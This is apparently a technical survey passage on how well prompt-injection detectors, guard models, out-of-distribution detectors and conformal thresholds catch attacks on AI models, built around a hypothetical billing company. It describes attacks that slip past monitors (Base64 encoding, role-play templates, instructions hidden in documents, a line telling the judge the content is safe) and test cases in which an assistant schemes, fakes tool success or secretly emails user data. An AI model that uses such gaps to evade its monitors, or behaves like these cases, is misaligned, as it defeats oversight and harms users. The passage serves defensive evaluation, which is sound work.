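*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tests comparing its own defence with existing products. Meta's PromptGuard caught every prompt that used the well-known AIM role-play template, but none of the requests encoded in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 request and 49% of the AIM prompts. Across all the attacks on one target model, PromptGuard caught 54% of the prompts, Llama Guard 4 68% and OpenAI's moderation tool 40%. These averages depend heavily on how many attacks of each kind the researchers included.

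The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of product. Fomin tested four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B, each on a smaller sample of harmless prompts and hidden instructions.

| Instructions to the judge | Hidden instructions caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request for a verdict** | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| **Names this kind of attack** | 23.5% | 0.5% |
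| **Gives three examples** | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| **Assigns the role of security analyst** | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack in the prompt doubled recall and reduced false alarms. The "security analyst" version had the highest recall, but it flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A fifth version asked the judge to reason first, and on adversarial inputs it always ran out of space before giving a verdict. Larger judges may be less sensitive to wording. Google's team tried eight other prompts on its Gemini judges and found no significant improvement.

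### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Shire and Kim focus on false alarms in their benchmark, PIDS-Bench. They trained three detectors and tested them alongside four existing ones. Their best, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 on an ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that set.

They then collected 872 harmless prompts that touched on subjects such as security, system prompts or model behaviour from public conversation and instruction datasets. The same detector flagged 31% of these prompts and 48% of another 600 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. These are stress tests, so the rates don't predict how often the detector would flag customers' prompts, but a company that sells security software could see many prompts like these.

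The false alarms seem to be partly caused by individual words. A list of hand-written keyword patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks on the ordinary test set, yet flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in the stress test. In the simplest trained detector, words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden" counted strongly towards classifying a prompt as an attack. That detector gave a 0.85 probability of attack to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

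Adding 419 similar harmless examples to the training data cut the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate on the researchers' own prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but on the public ones only from 31.4% to 31.0%. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the style of the added examples, much as Fomin's probes could exploit the source of a prompt. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either, because the detector gave about a third of the harmless prompts in the stress test a probability above 0.9.

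Domain shift, a change of subject, caused different failures in different subjects. A smaller detector called DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 44% of those phrased in programming terms. On legal texts it flagged 25% of harmless inputs, though this figure varied widely between training runs. An average over the four subjects would hide both problems.

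Structural shift, a change of format, mainly produced false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the stress test and put them inside JSON (a common data format), surrounded them with other text, or added an opening that looked like a system prompt. The DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of the prompts in JSON, 80% of those surrounded by text and 92% of those with the added opening. It flagged 38% of the full stress test before any reformatting, so the format accounts for only part of these false alarms. The existing products had similar trouble at their default thresholds.

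| Detector | Attacks caught on the ordinary test | Harmless prompts flagged in the stress test | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ProtectAI** | 86% | 22% | 45% |
| **DeBERTa-PI** | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| **Prompt Guard 2 (86M)** | 37% | 15% | 33% |
| **Llama Guard 3 (1B)** | 42% | 18% | 22% |

ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench but only 8% of Fomin's hidden instructions. Much of the difference is probably because many PIDS-Bench attacks openly tell the model to ignore its instructions or play a role, while Fomin's are placed inside emails, tables, code and tool output. A company whose assistant reads customers' invoices should give more weight to Fomin's figure.

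### Misses that look safe

When a detector misses an attack, its score may still be close enough to the threshold for an operator to treat the prompt with caution. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether this happens with ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. He set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, kept it fixed on other kinds of attack, and examined the scores of the attacks that each detector missed.

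All three detectors handled jailbreaks well, missing between 1% and 14%. They did much worse on documents that contained an instruction to change the answer's form, for instance by translating it or writing it in emoji. ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard each missed 69% of these, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 97%. ProtectAI's detector also flagged 40% of the same kinds of document with no attack, compared with 31% of those with one.

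Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's probability of attack. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly a result of the definition. If the threshold is 0.004, every missed attack has a p below 0.004, so severity must be above 0.996. But the missed attacks were well below the thresholds. Their average probabilities were between about 0.001 and 0.007, 2 to 30 times lower than the thresholds. Sending borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore recover few of them.

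The usual measure of calibration can hide this. It groups prompts by score and compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 prompts are attacks and a detector gives every prompt a 0.001 probability of being an attack. That matches the actual share, so the calibration error is zero, although the detector can't tell attacks from harmless prompts. On documents with scams or misinformation inserted, the larger Prompt Guard's calibration error was 0.06 by the usual measure, but 0.91 when Biswas calculated it on the attacks alone.

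If attacks are rare, a probability of 0.001 may be accurate given the limited information a weak detector gets from a prompt, so calling this "confidently wrong" is slightly harsh. The mistake is to treat a low score as evidence that this particular prompt is safe.

Biswas also ran the injected documents through Qwen2.5-7B, and about 41% of the attacks worked. Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. The two larger detectors missed 60% and 64% of the successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 97%.

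The surrounding text explains some of the misses. ProtectAI's detector gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average probability of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. Length did not cause the drop, because the average was 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text around each instruction but 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless padding. Prompt Guard gave these instructions low scores in every setting and seems to react mainly to harmful wording.

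Biswas also tested a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, using the probability it assigned to "yes" as a score. A score lets the operator adjust the threshold, unlike a yes-or-no verdict. The judge missed 81% of the instructions to change the form of the answer, yet its AUROC on them was 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the three detectors. A better threshold could therefore make the judge useful on these instructions, but not the detectors. However, a judge can follow instructions in the text it is checking. When Biswas added a line telling the judge that the content was safe, its miss rate on a mixed set of attacks rose from 71% to 81%. The same line made the two larger detectors catch more attacks.

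### What a buyer should ask to see

The billing company can ask a supplier for the following:

- **Results on datasets that played no part in training.** The supplier should list the training sources and give recall and the false-positive rate for each held-out dataset, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
- **Recall for each type of attack, at a stated false-positive rate.** The attacks should arrive in the form the company expects. If the assistant reads invoices, the test needs instructions hidden in invoices.
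- **False alarms on difficult harmless prompts.** These should come from real users, since a detector can learn the style of examples that the supplier wrote. Shire and Kim also recommend including such prompts in the data used to choose the threshold.
- **The scores of missed attacks.** If most are near zero, a plan to have staff review uncertain cases won't catch them.
- **The exact configuration.** For a judge, this means the model version and the full instructions. For a trained classifier, it means the threshold, the way the software splits long inputs, and how much the results vary between training runs.

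The company should then run its own trial. If the gate flags none of 3,000 harmless customer messages, the company can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate on such messages is below about 0.1%. Inserting 100 attacks into its own invoices would give the company a rougher estimate of recall. If the gate caught 80 of them, its true recall on attacks of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%.

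## Adding an out-of-distribution detector

Suppose that in the billing company's trial, the prompt classifier catches most of the attacks in invoices but gives near-zero scores to attacks in a format that its training data didn't include. The company could add an OOD detector, which needs no examples of attacks. No detector can recognise every kind of outside prompt, so each method relies on an assumption about how outside prompts differ from familiar ones.

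### Surprising text

A perplexity detector assumes that a language model will predict outside text badly. It averages the log-loss ℓ over all T tokens:

log perplexity = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / T, where ℓₜ = −log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

A token has a log-loss of about 2 if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 7, and about 8 if the probability was 1 in 3,000. The model should be trained specifically on the reference set. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict both sides of the safe conversations in their training data. They used its average perplexity on a new conversation as the OOD score.

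Average log-loss can hide a short anomaly. If every token in a 2,000-token conversation has a log-loss of 2, replacing 20 of them with tokens at 8 raises the average only to (1,980 × 2 + 20 × 8) / 2,000 = 2.06. Harmless conversations probably differ by much more than 0.06, so no practical threshold would catch the change. Feng and colleagues saw this in their tests when an assistant called the wrong tool. Only a few tokens were surprising, and the rest of the conversation diluted their effect on the average. Perplexity did help to detect sycophantic replies, which contained many surprising words of flattery.

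The company could instead use the highest average over any 20 consecutive tokens, which is 8 in this example. Long harmless conversations would then have more chances to set off the gate, as with the probes that used their highest score. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that keeps the whole sequence of values. At each token, it computes the entropy (a measure of spread) of an intermediate layer's next-token predictions. It then scores the prompt by the pattern of entropies along the text.

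### Unusual activations

Mahalanobis distance assumes that outside contexts produce unusual activations. The developer runs the reference set through a model, records a list of activations h for each context, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix contains the variance of each feature and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The score of a new context is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

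For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the score of a context with values a and b is

D = √((a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²))

Suppose one feature rises when a customer mentions a charge, the other rises when she mentions an invoice, and their correlation is 0.9. Prompts at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of √(0.8 / 0.19), or about 2.1, and the second has one of √(15.2 / 0.19), or about 8.9. The second is larger because prompts that are high on one feature and low on the other are very rare, while prompts that are high on both are fairly ordinary.

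Σ is hard to estimate. A model such as Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the billing company has only 5,000 test questions. Some directions will seem to have almost no variance by chance, and a harmless new prompt that varies in one of them will get a very high score. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, lists this sensitivity as a main limitation of the method, along with the assumption that familiar data form roughly an ellipse.

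*TrajGuard* (2026) makes the calculation more stable by keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most and by shrinking the estimated covariances. But dropping the other directions can remove the signal. In the two-feature example, the direction of greatest variation runs through (2, 2). A detector that kept only this direction would place (2, −2) at the mean and give it a score of 0.

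*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the clearest anomalies appear in directions with little ordinary variation. Its detector measures how the activations change from one layer to the next. Within each layer, it divides each feature's deviation by its standard deviation and ignores correlations between features. Ignoring correlations requires far fewer estimates, but it would give both points in the example a score of 2.8.

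### Boxes around clusters

A single ellipse also fits badly if familiar prompts form several groups. Suppose refund questions cluster around (0, 0) and invoice questions around (10, 10). The mean is (5, 5), so a prompt there has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, even though no familiar prompts are near it.

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, draw a separate box around each cluster. They start with a model that a developer has fine-tuned using LoRA, a cheap method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They take the features from one of these added matrices, sort the training questions into clusters, and record the lowest value lⱼ and highest value uⱼ of each feature j in each cluster. Then they enlarge each box in proportion to the feature's standard deviation σⱼ in that cluster:

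lⱼ − Δσⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ + Δσⱼ

The detector flags a question if it falls outside every box. If one feature runs from 2 to 5 in a cluster with a standard deviation of 1, setting Δ to 0.5 extends the range to 1.5–5.5. The developer chooses Δ so that the boxes accept 95% of familiar questions. Boxes have a weakness that an ellipse doesn't, which is that they ignore correlations within a cluster. In the earlier example, a box that runs from −2 to 2 on both features contains (2, −2) as well as (2, 2).

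Wu and colleagues tested this on a small model fine-tuned on medical exam questions, with 100 questions from each outside subject.

| Questions | Rejected by boxes | Rejected by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrased medical questions** | 3% | 7% |
| **Anatomy** | 55% | 25% |
| **Biology** | 58% | 49% |
| **Nutrition** | 91% | 35% |
| **Law** | 95% | 96% |
| **Computer science** | 84% | 77% |

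Much of the advantage came from an extra fine-tuning step that pulled the features of each question and its paraphrase closer together. Without it, the boxes that came closest to this setting rejected 9% of the paraphrases and only 22% of the anatomy questions. The tests also don't show whether rejecting a question was right. Wu and colleagues want to filter out questions beyond the model's competence, but they don't report how often the model answered the anatomy questions correctly, and a medical model may well be good at anatomy.

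### Neighbours and typical prompts

In its simplest form, a nearest-neighbour detector scores a new prompt by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the overall shape of the familiar data.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, develop a more elaborate version called T3. An embedding model turns each of the m reference prompts into a vector. T3 draws a ball around each one, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours in the reference set, so the balls are small where prompts are crowded. New prompts arrive in a batch of n, and T3 draws a similar ball around each of them, this time reaching its k nearest neighbours in the batch. Then it computes four numbers for each new prompt:

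- **Precision** is 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k × m.
- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Precision and recall do not have their usual meanings here. Three embedding models give 12 numbers in all. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of safe prompts and flags unusual ones. A familiar prompt lies inside k reference balls on average, and its own ball contains on average k/n of the reference prompts, which is 5% when k = 5 and n = 100.

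The last two numbers, recall and coverage, depend on what else is in the batch. If 100 versions of one attack arrive together, their nearest neighbours are each other, so their balls are tiny and probably contain no reference prompts. But if one attack arrives with 99 ordinary requests, its ball must be large enough to reach five of those requests. It will then contain 5% of the reference prompts on average, just as a familiar prompt's ball would, because ordinary requests and reference prompts come from the same distribution. Recall and coverage therefore can't help detect an attack that arrives alone among ordinary requests.

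### Disagreement between models

An ensemble detector assumes that models with similar training will agree on familiar prompts and disagree on others. The developer trains K guard models and uses either the variance of their scores or the highest score:

variance = [(S₁ − S̄)² + … + (S_K − S̄)²] / K, where S̄ is the average score

Suppose five guards give an odd prompt scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.90. The disagreement is a reason to flag the prompt, even though the average score is only 0.20. If all five had given it 0.02, the ensemble would have added nothing. Such agreement is quite likely when all five were trained on the same examples.

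### What detectors add to a guard model

Feng and colleagues compared several of these methods on a benchmark they call MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. They trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations, deliberately leaving out certain kinds of failure. They did this because suppliers train existing guard models on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that would be new to them, and developers would probably have trained the next generation of models on any the researchers found.

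The language models underlying the guard models had probably seen jailbreaks and insecure code in their original training text. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because guard models mostly learn what counts as unsafe in later training. They also had a language model check the training data for examples of the omitted failures. It usually found them in less than 1% of conversations, but in 7.8% for one kind of failure. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checker.

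Four of the seven test sets have unfamiliar prompts:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as a harmful request in code.
- **Deception about missing or failed tools**, in which the assistant invents a tool or reports success after an error.
- **Hidden tool calls.** In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code**, in which the assistant answers a programming request with code that an attacker could exploit.

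The other three are the sets with ordinary prompts and scheming, extremely sycophantic or controlling replies.

The researchers added the detector's score to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores were much smaller, so the gate multiplies the distance by a weight λ before adding it to the guard's score. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 5, and the guard gives two conversations a score of −3 each, which means they look safe. If their distances are 60 and 90, their combined scores are 3 and 6, and the gate flags only the second. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, so they didn't need outside examples to set it.

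Each figure is the share of conversations flagged by a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar unsafe conversations** | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| **Jailbreaks** | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| **Missing or failed tools** | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
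| **Hidden tool calls** | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| **Insecure code** | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Scheming** | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| **Extreme sycophancy** | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| **Controlling replies** | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of the above** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **Harmless Swahili conversations** | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

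The detectors helped a lot with jailbreaks and moderately with the unusual replies, but deceptive tool use and insecure code remained almost undetected. On those sets, using both detectors was worse than using Mahalanobis distance alone. An ensemble of five guards had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard, because its members' scores were highly correlated.

Mahalanobis distance helped most when it used the guard model's activations at the last token, which gave the average recall of 44.8%. Averaging the activations over all tokens, or taking them from the model before guard training, gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, hardly better than using no detector. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the outside test sets themselves, so the 44.8% may be slightly too high.

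To explain why some sets were harder, the researchers plotted the activations of a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. The model had learned to make that distinction, and many other differences had apparently collapsed, as with the cats and dogs in the image classifier. The researchers report that Mahalanobis distance helped most on the sets furthest from this line. But this pattern holds only if the gains are measured relative to the guard's own recall. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, but recall on sycophancy, which lies close to the line, rose more in absolute terms, by 6.5 percentage points.

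A company can also raise recall by accepting more false alarms. If it accepted them on 2% of familiar conversations, the guard alone would have an average recall of 44.1%, almost as high as the guard with both detectors at 1%. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall by only 1.2 percentage points at a 0.5% false-positive rate but by 12.2 points at 2%, so it is more useful to a company that can tolerate more false alarms.

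A larger guard model is another option, but the results were mixed. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7% recall, while a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector averaged 36.0%. In the Gemma family, the largest guard with both detectors did worse than the middle one. The researchers suspect that their training settings didn't suit the largest guard.

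Training the guard on examples of other failures helped more than adding detectors in some cases. When Feng and colleagues trained a guard on six of the outside sets and tested it on the seventh, it caught 82% of the scheming and 41% of the hidden tool calls, compared with 51% and 2% for the original guard with both detectors. Part of the gain on hidden tool calls came from training on the other set about tools, which is similar. The guard with extra training caught 61% of the jailbreaks, fewer than the original guard caught with the detectors, and only 2% of the insecure code.

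### Twenty Swahili conversations

The main drawback of Mahalanobis distance, shown in the last row of the table, is that it flagged more of the Swahili than perplexity did. Perplexity flagged only 10.9% of it and still provided more than half of the improvement in average recall, so it might be a better choice for a company with customers in many languages.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

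Twenty examples can make such a difference in a large reference set because a few extreme examples are enough to stretch the ellipse towards them. Suppose that, in one direction, familiar contexts have a variance of 1 and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean. If 20 out of 40,000 reference examples are in Swahili, the variance in that direction rises to about 1 + (20/40,000) × 100² = 6. The score of a Swahili conversation then falls from 100 to 100/√6, or about 41.

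The same stretching also makes harmful Swahili look more familiar. MOOD has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged average recall doesn't show how well the repaired gate would catch them. The gate would depend more on the guard model, which flagged none of the harmless Swahili and may not flag harmful Swahili either. The company would need to test the gate on harmful Swahili before relying on the repair.

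Somebody also has to check the 20 examples. Feng and colleagues could be fairly sure theirs were harmless because they machine-translated them from conversations already labelled safe. The billing company would take its examples from its logs, so it would need a Swahili reader to check both the customers' messages and the assistant's replies. A translation tool might miss a coded request or a subtly wrong answer. Customers' messages may also differ from machine translations, for instance by mixing in English, so the company might need more than 20 examples.

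Even careful reading can confirm only that those conversations were harmless. To count Swahili as assessed, the company would have to know how well its assistant works in Swahili. Twenty conversations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 15%. Adding the conversations to the reference set stops most of the false alarms even if the assistant works poorly in Swahili, so the company should evaluate the assistant in Swahili before updating the detector.

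### Why *Trust The Typical* reports better results

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 outperforms guard models on many benchmarks without training on any harmful examples. They fitted it to about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. Fewer seem to be enough, since its AUROC on several benchmarks came close to 0.9 with 1,000 prompts.

The rates they report for their main measure appear to be the share of harmful prompts that get through when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. They define the measure the other way around, as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector's threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. But in one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, the rate is 22.17%,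 which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. A lower rate is better under either definition.

| Benchmark | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| **OffensEval** (offensive social media posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| **AdvBench** (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| **JailbreakBench** | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| **HarmBench** (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| **XSTest** | 87.6% | 73.8% |

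Ganguly and colleagues give 75.2% as the best competing result on OffensEval, but their tables include a better one, 51.7%, from a commercial tool, Perspective API. T3 still has a large lead on OffensEval. On HarmBench, however, a version of Llama Guard that outputs a continuous score did better than T3.

Much of the contrast with MOOD comes from the test sets. In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from the instruction collections and the harmful ones from elsewhere, such as social media. A detector could do well on OffensEval by distinguishing posts from instructions, even if it couldn't recognize offensive content. The tests would have needed harmless posts to rule this out. MOOD's scheming, sycophantic and controlling replies are harder to detect in this respect because they answer the same kinds of prompt as the familiar conversations.

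Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which both groups came from the same source, using replies that human raters had preferred as the familiar data and the rejected replies as the outside data. Every method they tried, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies also contained a lot of toxic text and the pairs often differed very little. That is a fair explanation, but a company whose logs contain some abuse would have a milder version of the same problem.

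The two benchmarks also differ in how they handle harmless unfamiliar prompts. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one multilingual benchmark, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that it recognises harm in any language. But that benchmark supplied only the harmful prompts, and the safe ones came from a separate collection of conversations. A detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language could therefore have scored well, and some detectors do behave this way on MOOD's harmless Swahili set.

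T3 also did fairly well on a benchmark that measures false alarms on harmless prompts that look dangerous. For this test, however, the researchers had fitted it to 3,500 safe prompts from the same benchmark. A detector fitted to ordinary customer questions would probably score such prompts as much more unusual.

MOOD also allows false alarms on only 1% of familiar safe conversations, while T3's figures seem to allow 5%. At 5%, T3 would catch about 55% of JailbreakBench, while the guard with both detectors catches 70% of MOOD's jailbreaks at 1%. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that T3's advantage is much smaller than the headline figures imply.

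T3 is more accurate when it processes prompts in batches. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the two numbers that depend on the batch, its error rate in four tests rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. A company that receives isolated attacks should probably expect error rates closer to 21–35%. The embedding model also matters. In runs with larger embedding models, T3's error rate on OffensEval was about 40% instead of 2.0%.

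In the same paper, a simple distance score (Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings) did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench. This means the harmful requests tended to lie closer to the centre of the familiar data than ordinary safe prompts did, possibly because many of them are short, plain English instructions. A detector that flags only distant prompts will miss attacks like these, which is a good reason to keep the prompt classifier.

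### Retraining on what the detector finds

An OOD detector can also help improve the classifier. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that looks for new kinds of jailbreak and then trains a guard model to recognise them. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose assistant answers customers' questions about accounts and invoices.

In a first test on harmful requests from a public dataset, Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests but only 20% after an attack hid them in program code, and 12% when they were in Base64.

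AdaptiveGuard starts with GPT-2, a small and old language model, which Yang and colleagues trained on 19,138 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe. For a new prompt, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and uses the smaller of the two:

OOD score = min(D_safe, D_unsafe)

A plain harmful request should therefore count as familiar, while a strange new jailbreak should be far from both averages. Unlike the detectors in MOOD, this one was also trained on many attacks, with 17,176 jailbreak prompts as examples of outside data.

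The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, better than three alternatives based on the classifier's confidence, a likelihood ratio and disagreement. By these figures, it flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, even though the threshold was set to flag 1% of the training prompts.

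The test included no harmless prompts in unusual formats. One of the ten attacks was a translation into Zulu, and, given the Swahili result, the detector might well flag a harmless question in Zulu too. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, so it might also have learned to treat length as a sign of an attack.

Yang and colleagues then updated the guard on one flagged jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It typically reached its best recall after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. Attacks with a fixed template were the easiest to learn, while Base64 and Zulu attacks took longer. With LoRA updates, the guard kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts, but that score fell to 80% when the researchers updated all its weights.

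In this experiment, every prompt used for retraining was a jailbreak, because the researchers had selected only the ones that the detector flagged correctly. An operator wouldn't know which flags were correct. If 10 of the billing company's next 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a detector with these error rates will flag nearly all 10, along with about 350 ordinary prompts. If the company trained its guard to treat all of them as attacks, the guard would start to block ordinary customers. If the company instead added them all to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with their Swahili examples, the detector would start to treat jailbreaks as familiar. The OOD score doesn't separate the jailbreaks from the ordinary prompts, so a person or another reliable check has to sort them first.

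## Setting the threshold

The billing company now has a guard model and an OOD detector, and each gives every prompt a score. The company still has to decide how high a score must be before the gate acts. It starts from a false-positive budget, the largest share of harmless prompts it is willing to flag, which depends on what a false alarm costs. With a budget of 1%, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the gate, including the model version, any written instructions, the way it splits long inputs and the reference set.
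2. Score a calibration set of harmless prompts that played no part in training or in the reference set.
3. Set the threshold at the score that 1% of these prompts exceed.
4. Count the false alarms on separate harmless traffic.

The gate flags 1% of the calibration set by construction, so only the last step tests the threshold. The company has to start again after any change to the gate, because the same prompts may then get different scores.

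### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, gives step 3 a guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers of this kind. For n calibration prompts and a new prompt x, they compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The gate flags x if p(x) is no larger than the budget. With 200 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, it flags x only if at most one calibration prompt scores at least as high as x, so the threshold is the second-highest calibration score. If x is harmless and equally likely to have any rank among the 201 prompts, its chance of ranking in the top two and being flagged is 2/201, or just under 1%.

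This works for any detector, even one that gives random scores, because the guarantee limits only false alarms and doesn't cover recall. The guarantee assumes that the calibration prompts and the harmless prompts in deployment are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 201 prompts is equally likely.

The company can't assume that harmless traffic will stay the same as in its tests. It wants a gate because it expects some traffic to differ, and harmless traffic can change as easily as harmful traffic. Bista and colleagues note that if harmless traffic changes, the false-positive rate can rise to α + ε, where α is the budget and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless traffic. That distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of prompts.

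Suppose 2% of harmless customers start writing in Swahili, where none did before. Then ε can be as large as 2%, and the limit rises from 1% to 3%. If the detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili messages, as one did in tests by Feng and colleagues, it would flag 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4% = 2.9% of all harmless messages, which is close to the limit. The company can't calculate ε in advance, because it doesn't know who its new customers will be.

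The assumption can also fail if the company takes its harmless examples only from prompts that an older gate admitted. This leaves out the harmless prompts with the highest scores, so the company sets the threshold too low. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied a similar filter to harmless traffic assembled to test a monitor. Dropping every prompt that a safety classifier scored above 0.5 removed 62% of the creative writing.

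Leaving attacks in the calibration set causes the opposite error. With 2,000 calibration prompts and a 1% budget, the threshold is the 20th-highest score. If 200 of the prompts are attacks and score higher than all the harmless ones, the threshold falls among the attacks' scores, and the gate flags only about one similar attack in ten.

Setting a threshold for a prompted judge can also be difficult because the judge may use only a few different scores. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was malicious, it gave only 11 different answers across the collection. A threshold chosen in the ordinary way to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0% of them. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

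GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores, so there were few thresholds to choose from. One threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails with a recall of 88.7%, and the next higher one flagged 0.1% with a recall of 56.4%. Averaging three runs at a nonzero temperature produced finer scores, which gave a recall of 73.2% with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could be treated differently on different days.

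### How many harmless prompts it takes

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a company has only one set, which may produce a false-positive rate above the budget. For a 1% budget and scores without ties, the true false-positive rate varies as follows.

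| Calibration prompts | Threshold | Range of the true rate in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **200** | 2nd-highest score | 0.18% to 2.35% |
| **2,000** | 20th-highest score | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| **20,000** | 200th-highest score | 0.9% to 1.1% |

A threshold set to flag 1% of a sample of 200 prompts depends on only the two highest scores. There is a 40% chance that the true flag rate is above 1%, and a 9% chance that it is above 2%.

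Bates and colleagues therefore propose a stronger guarantee, which holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. This requires a stricter threshold. With 2,000 prompts, the company would use the 13th-highest score instead of the 20th, which lowers the average false-positive rate to 0.65% and probably reduces recall. With 200 prompts, even if the company used the highest score, the true rate would exceed 1% for 13% of calibration sets. It would need at least 299 prompts to meet the guarantee.

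*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) sets a minimum calibration size for its guarantee. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold at every threshold at once needs a larger correction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) compares three finite-sample corrections and finds that one based on Monte Carlo simulation gives the tightest limits.

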